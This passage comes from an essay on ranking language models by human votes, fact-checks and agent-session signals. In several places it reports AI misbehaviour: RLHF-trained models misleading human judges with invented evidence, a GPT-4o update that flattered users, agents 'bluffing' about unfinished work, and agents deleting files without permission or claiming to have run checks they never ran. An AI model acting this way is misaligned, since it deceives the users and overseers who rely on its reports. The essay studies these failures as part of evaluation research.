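| Voters and expert 1 | 72.8% | 74.6% | 73.8% | 67.1% |
| Voters and expert 2 | 77.8% | 73.0% | 83.1% | 70.7% |
| Expert 1 and expert 2 | 89.8% | 79.1% | 79.4% | 75.6% |

In the Llama battles, voters agreed with the first expert no more often than they would by chance. The margin of error is about 7 points, so there may have been some real agreement, but this experiment is weak evidence for it. In the GPT-3.5 battles, the second expert agreed with the voters more often than with the other expert.

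A ranking can be right even if many individual votes are wrong. Voters and experts all put GPT-4 Turbo well ahead of both rivals, but the voters gave it a smaller lead. Voters preferred it in 81.2% of its battles against Llama, while the two experts preferred it in 89.4% and 86.9%. On Arena's scale, the voters' lead is about 254 points and the experts' leads are about 330 and 370. Reversing about 9% of the experts' verdicts at random would shrink the lead by the same amount, so careless voting could explain the difference without any bias towards Llama.

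### Mistakes and differences of taste

Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the gap between voters and experts to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. They say experts disagree with each other because many prompts have no correct answer, and a reasonable person could defend either choice.

A 60–40 split in favor of answer A can occur because everyone would prefer A after a careful reading but 40% of voters slipped, or because 40% of people really do prefer B. Asking the same people again would help to separate these cases. Voters who slip at random would give the same verdict twice only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), while voters with settled tastes would repeat their choice every time. Arena normally gets only one vote per battle, so its votes can't be used to tell these cases apart.

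Zhang, Wang and colleagues (*Diverging Preferences*, 2024) studied datasets in which several people had judged each pair. They sorted the causes of disagreement into four classes: unclear prompts, the style of the answer, refusals and labelling errors. Most of the disagreement did not come from labelling errors. For example, someone who asks for "something about the French Revolution" might want a paragraph or an essay, and two labellers who guess differently will prefer different answers.

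Zhang and colleagues found that the scores of ordinary reward models, trained with the Bradley–Terry loss, did not distinguish pairs on which people were unanimous from pairs on which a majority outvoted a minority. LLM judges also consistently picked a winner on the divided pairs. A policy model trained on such scores would learn to satisfy the majority every time, even when it might be better to ask the user which version they wanted.

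A vote records only an overall preference, so developers also can't learn from it what to fix. Sharifymoghaddam, Upadhyay and colleagues (2025), in *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets*, call battles over complex questions that require searching for information "neither explanatory nor diagnostic". A developer whose model loses 55% of such battles can't tell from the votes whether to improve its search, its factual accuracy or its writing.

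### Wrong answers that look right

Voters' random mistakes narrow the measured gaps between models but usually don't change their order. Mistakes distort the ranking more when one model's errors are harder to notice than another's.

Suppose models A and B each answer 20% of prompts wrongly, independently of each other. When exactly one answer is wrong, voters who notice the error pick the other answer, and the rest pick at random. In all other battles, the votes split evenly. If voters notice 75% of B's errors but only 25% of A's, A will win 54% of battles and lead by 28 rating points, although the two models are equally accurate. That lead is larger than the 18-point gap between first and twelfth place on Arena in September 2026. Collecting more votes would make the estimate of the lead more precise but would not correct the bias.

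*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) provides experimental evidence that tone can hide errors in this way. Language models wrote answers that varied in assertiveness and complexity, and people marked the errors in them. People underestimated the number of factual errors in assertive answers. Overall preference scores also gave too little weight to factuality. The researchers found preliminary signs that training on human feedback makes models more assertive, which would make their errors harder to catch.

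Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of training more directly in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. People had three to ten minutes to decide whether an answer was correct, and the team compared their verdicts with known solutions. The tasks were questions about long passages from the QuALITY dataset and programming problems from the APPS dataset. After RLHF, the models were better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points on QuALITY and 18.3 points on APPS.

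Nobody had trained these models to deceive, but their reward came from human judgments or from models of those judgments, so a convincing wrong answer earned as much as a right one. On QuALITY, the trained models sometimes invented evidence or quoted it selectively. On APPS, they wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the simple tests people tried. The models were small by today's standards and the time limits were strict, but three minutes is probably longer than most Arena voters spend on a battle.

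### Adding fact-checks to the votes

In July 2026, Arena launched an optional version of its text and search rankings that combines votes with automatic fact-checks. A program splits the answers from a sample of battles into single claims and keeps those that a web search could settle. A system of search agents then estimates the probability that each claim is true. If t_A and t_B are the average probabilities for the two answers, the factual result of the battle is

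σ((t_A − t_B)/T),

where T is a constant chosen so that these results vary about as much as human votes do. The fit then finds the strengths that minimise

(1 − w) × loss on votes + w × loss on factual results.

The default weight w is 0.25. If neither answer contains a checkable claim, only the vote counts. If only one answer makes claims and they are mostly true, the factual result is a tie, but if they are mostly false, that answer loses.

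Arena has labelled more than 2 million claims from about 170,000 battles. Answers in the text arena averaged five claims, of which 87% were true. If errors were independent, about half the answers with five claims would contain at least one false claim (1 − 0.87⁵). Errors probably cluster in certain answers, so the real share is likely lower, but voters must still see false claims regularly.

Across models, preference and factuality had only a weak positive correlation. OpenAI's models and xAI's Grok models mostly held steady or gained as the weight on factuality rose, while Anthropic's and Google's held steady or lost. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 fell sharply. Most of the models that voters liked best also fell. This doesn't show that popular models are less accurate than others, because the leaders on one measure will usually rank lower on another that is only weakly correlated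 with it.

The correlation shows that a high vote score is weak evidence of factual accuracy. It does not follow that voters prefer false claims, because models also differ in clarity, tone and how much useful detail they give. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* explains that style control is meant to remove some of those influences, whereas the fact-check is a direct test for errors.

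The fact-checks also require judgment. The search agents can be wrong, particularly about subjects on which the web is unreliable. The average counts every claim equally, so one false claim in ten lowers it by the same amount whether the claim concerns a film's release date or the dose of a drug. No experiment can establish that 25% is the right weight, because the right weight depends on how much accuracy a user would give up for a more helpful answer.

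### When feedback rewards flattery

Votes can also reward answers that please users at the expense of their interests. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company thought that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and noted that user feedback sometimes favors agreeable answers. Before release, automatic tests looked good and the users who tried the model in a comparison test seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery in its release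 process, so it trusted the favorable results and released the update.

This case is close to the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues measured, with user approval as the imperfect score. Unlike a vote in a battle, a thumbs-up rates one answer without a rival, but users give both kinds of feedback right after reading. Someone who asks whether to quit a job may like an enthusiastic reply today and regret following it a year later, and neither kind of feedback would record the regret.

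### Whose preference the ranking reflects

A ranking also averages the preferences of whoever happened to vote. In its HUMAINE study, the recruitment company Prolific controlled who voted by recruiting 23,404 people from 22 demographic groups in the United States and Britain. Participants compared 28 models, two at a time, through ordinary conversations. They judged which model was better at the task, at communicating, at adapting to the conversation, and on trust, ethics and safety, and chose an overall winner.

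The team fitted a version of the Bradley–Terry model that allows for ties and for differences between groups, then weighted each group by its share of the population in census data. If older people made up 15% of a panel but 30% of the population, for example, the weighting would double their influence. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, with a 95.6% probability of being the best model overall.

People's preferences differed more by age than by any other characteristic the team examined, and some models' ranks changed substantially between age groups. A platform whose voters are mostly young could therefore produce a precise ranking that would be wrong for older users. Arena doesn't recruit its voters by group, and its votes can't show how much this matters without information about who cast them.

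An average can hide such differences. In an invented example, two groups of equal size compare three models, and the table gives the share of each group that prefers the first model named.

| Comparison | Group 1 | Group 2 | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| X against Z | 57% | 19% | 38% |
| Y against Z | 19% | 57% | 38% |
| X against Y | 85% | 15% | 50% |

Z leads the other two models by about 85 points in the combined votes, but most people in group 1 prefer X to Z, and most people in group 2 prefer Y to Z. A company that must give everyone the same model should choose Z, while anyone choosing for a single group should ignore the overall ranking. Reweighting the groups to match a census would not resolve this disagreement, because no single ranking can be right for both groups.

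HUMAINE's participants declared a tie in 65% of comparisons on trust, ethics and safety, but in only 10% when choosing an overall winner. Most ordinary conversations give a model no chance to do anything dangerous, so participants had little to compare, and the ties do not mean that the models were equally safe. An Arena score is poor evidence of safety for the same reason, and Chiang and colleagues acknowledged that their platform measured helpfulness and left safety out.

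### Ranking agents without votes

Agents, language models that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a command line, are harder to compare by vote. Arena reported that sessions in its Agent Mode averaged about 16.5 tool calls in one week of 2026, and that each coding session produced roughly 1,000 lines of code. Few people would wait for two agents to finish the same coding job and read both programs.

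Agent Arena, launched in June 2026, therefore gives the user one agent and picks the underlying model at random. Each session produces outcomes, such as whether the user approved the result. In outline, the effect of a model is

average outcome with this model − average outcome across all models,

where each model counts equally in the second average, however many sessions it had. If four models succeed in 70%, 60%, 60% and 50% of their sessions, the average is 60%, and the first model has an effect of +10 points. Random assignment makes this a fair comparison, because no model systematically gets the easier tasks. If users picked their own models, they might save the hardest work for the one they trusted most. Recent sessions get more weight, so that the results keep up with changes in the tasks and models.

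The first leaderboard averaged the effects on five signals.

| Signal | What it measured at launch |
|---|---|
| Confirmed success | Whether the user's last click on a task was approval or disapproval |
| Praise vs. complaint | Whether explicit praise in the user's messages outnumbered complaints |
| Steerability | Whether the agent fixed a mistake after the user corrected it |
| Bash recovery | How many further commands the agent needed after a failed one |
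| Tool hallucination | Whether the agent called a tool that does not exist |

These signals come from people doing their own work, and some record things a user would never notice, such as a failed command in the middle of a long job. The method can also measure what a model costs in practice. Arena found that some models with lower prices cost more per session because they took more steps or needed more turns to satisfy the user.

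But most users probably don't click a button after each task, and a model can affect who does. Suppose two models each do 700 of 1,000 tasks well, and a tenth of the satisfied users click to approve. With the first model, a tenth of the dissatisfied users click to disapprove, which gives 70 approvals and 30 disapprovals. With the second, only a twentieth of the dissatisfied users click, perhaps because the others leave in frustration, which gives 70 approvals and 15 disapprovals. If the score counted only tasks with a click, the models would have success rates of 70% and 82%, although both did 70% of tasks well. Random assignment can't prevent this, because the difference in who clicks arises after the session has begun.

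Praise has the same weakness as votes. Arena found that agents sometimes present incomplete work as finished, which it calls "bluffing". A user who believes the agent may thank it, and that praise will count as a success.

### Changing the signals

In autumn 2026, Arena revised two signals that had counted only sessions in which something had already gone wrong. Under the old versions, a model got no credit for avoiding mistakes.

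Suppose model A makes mistakes in 10 of 100 tasks and fixes 5 of them after a correction, while model B makes mistakes in 40 and fixes 28. B would have the higher original steerability score, 70% to 50%, even though it leaves 12 mistakes unfixed and A leaves only 5. Since 30 September, the score has covered every turn that Arena can judge, and repeated corrections count more than a single correction that the agent resolves at once.

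Bash recovery became Bash Reliability on 12 October. It now measures the share of commands that fail, so a session without failures improves a model's score. This is a clear improvement, but an agent could lower its failure rate by issuing many easy commands. For example, an agent with two failures in 10 commands has a rate of 20%, and 30 more commands that all succeed would lower it to 5%.

Arena also changed how it detects failures. The original rules counted some searches as failures when they had correctly found nothing, and missed errors hidden inside longer commands. An LLM judge now considers the purpose and outcome of each command, the cause of any error and whether the agent fixed it within the same command. The judge can use context that fixed rules miss, but its errors now affect the ranking, and LLM judges have known biases. Having people check a sample of each model's commands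 would show whether the judge is equally accurate for all models.

Many models changed rank after the October revision, although the recorded sessions were the same. The choice of signals can also change a ranking without any change in the agents' behavior. On 22 November, Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 first with 1,487 points, 107 ahead of Claude Opus 5.5. On task completion alone, Claude Sonnet 5.5 led with 1,346 points, followed by Fable with 1,338 and Opus with 1,334. Fable's large overall lead therefore comes from the other signals, which are praise, steerability and Bash Reliability. Fable's median cost per task was $33.11, compared with $8.38 for Sonnet.

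### Failures that users may not notice

On 8 October 2026, Arena introduced the Alignment Index, which covers failures such as unauthorised actions, false attribution and claims to have finished incomplete work. Arena compared 27 models across 90,000 agent sessions. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the best, and newer generations generally did better than older ones. But even leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks they hadn't.

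A user's approval does little to reveal such failures. A user who reads that all tests passed has reason to click "approve", and only the command log will show that the agent ran none. The index is designed to find this kind of evidence, so it suits the problem better than a vote does.

However, rare failures are hard to measure precisely. The 90,000 sessions come to about 3,300 per model. If a model fails in a certain way in 1% of its sessions, the margin of error is about 0.3 percentage points, so the data would not clearly distinguish it from a model that fails that way in 1.3%.

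False alarms are a larger problem. Suppose 1% of sessions contain a failure, and a judge catches 90% of these failures but also flags 1% of the sound sessions. Just over half of its flags will be wrong. The judge must also interpret what the user allowed. If someone tells an agent to tidy a folder, deleting old drafts might be what they wanted or a serious breach of trust.

Another approach is *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, which Arena described in November 2026. Agents that can operate a computer try out a finished application and evaluate it. Training a model with this kind of judge as the only source of reward raised its score by 50 Arena points. Trying an application can reveal a broken button that a reader of the code would miss, but the agent still has to decide what the application was supposed to do.

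### Why votes are still useful

Most alternatives to votes need a standard written in advance, and many requests, such as for a wedding toast or a difficult email to a friend, have none. For these tasks, quality depends in large part on what readers prefer. A 2024 conference poster by Chiang and colleagues goes further and calls human satisfaction "the ultimate end-to-end metric". The GPT-4o update is a good reason to doubt that this holds for every use, since users can be satisfied with advice that harms them.

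Votes also come with new prompts from real users. Chiang and colleagues divide tests by whether their questions are fixed or fresh and by whether they use correct answers or human preferences. Tests with fixed questions and known answers are inexpensive to run and repeatable, but models may have seen the questions in training, and the tests leave out the back-and-forth of ordinary use. Programming contests supply fresh questions with checkable answers, but they only cover programming. Arena can cover poetry, medical questions and holiday plans on the same day because nobody has to prepare an answer key.

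A useless model can also score well on a measure that ignores votes. A model that refuses every question makes no false claims, so the fact-check would never lower its score. Such a model would lose the votes, so Arena keeps three quarters of the default weight on them.
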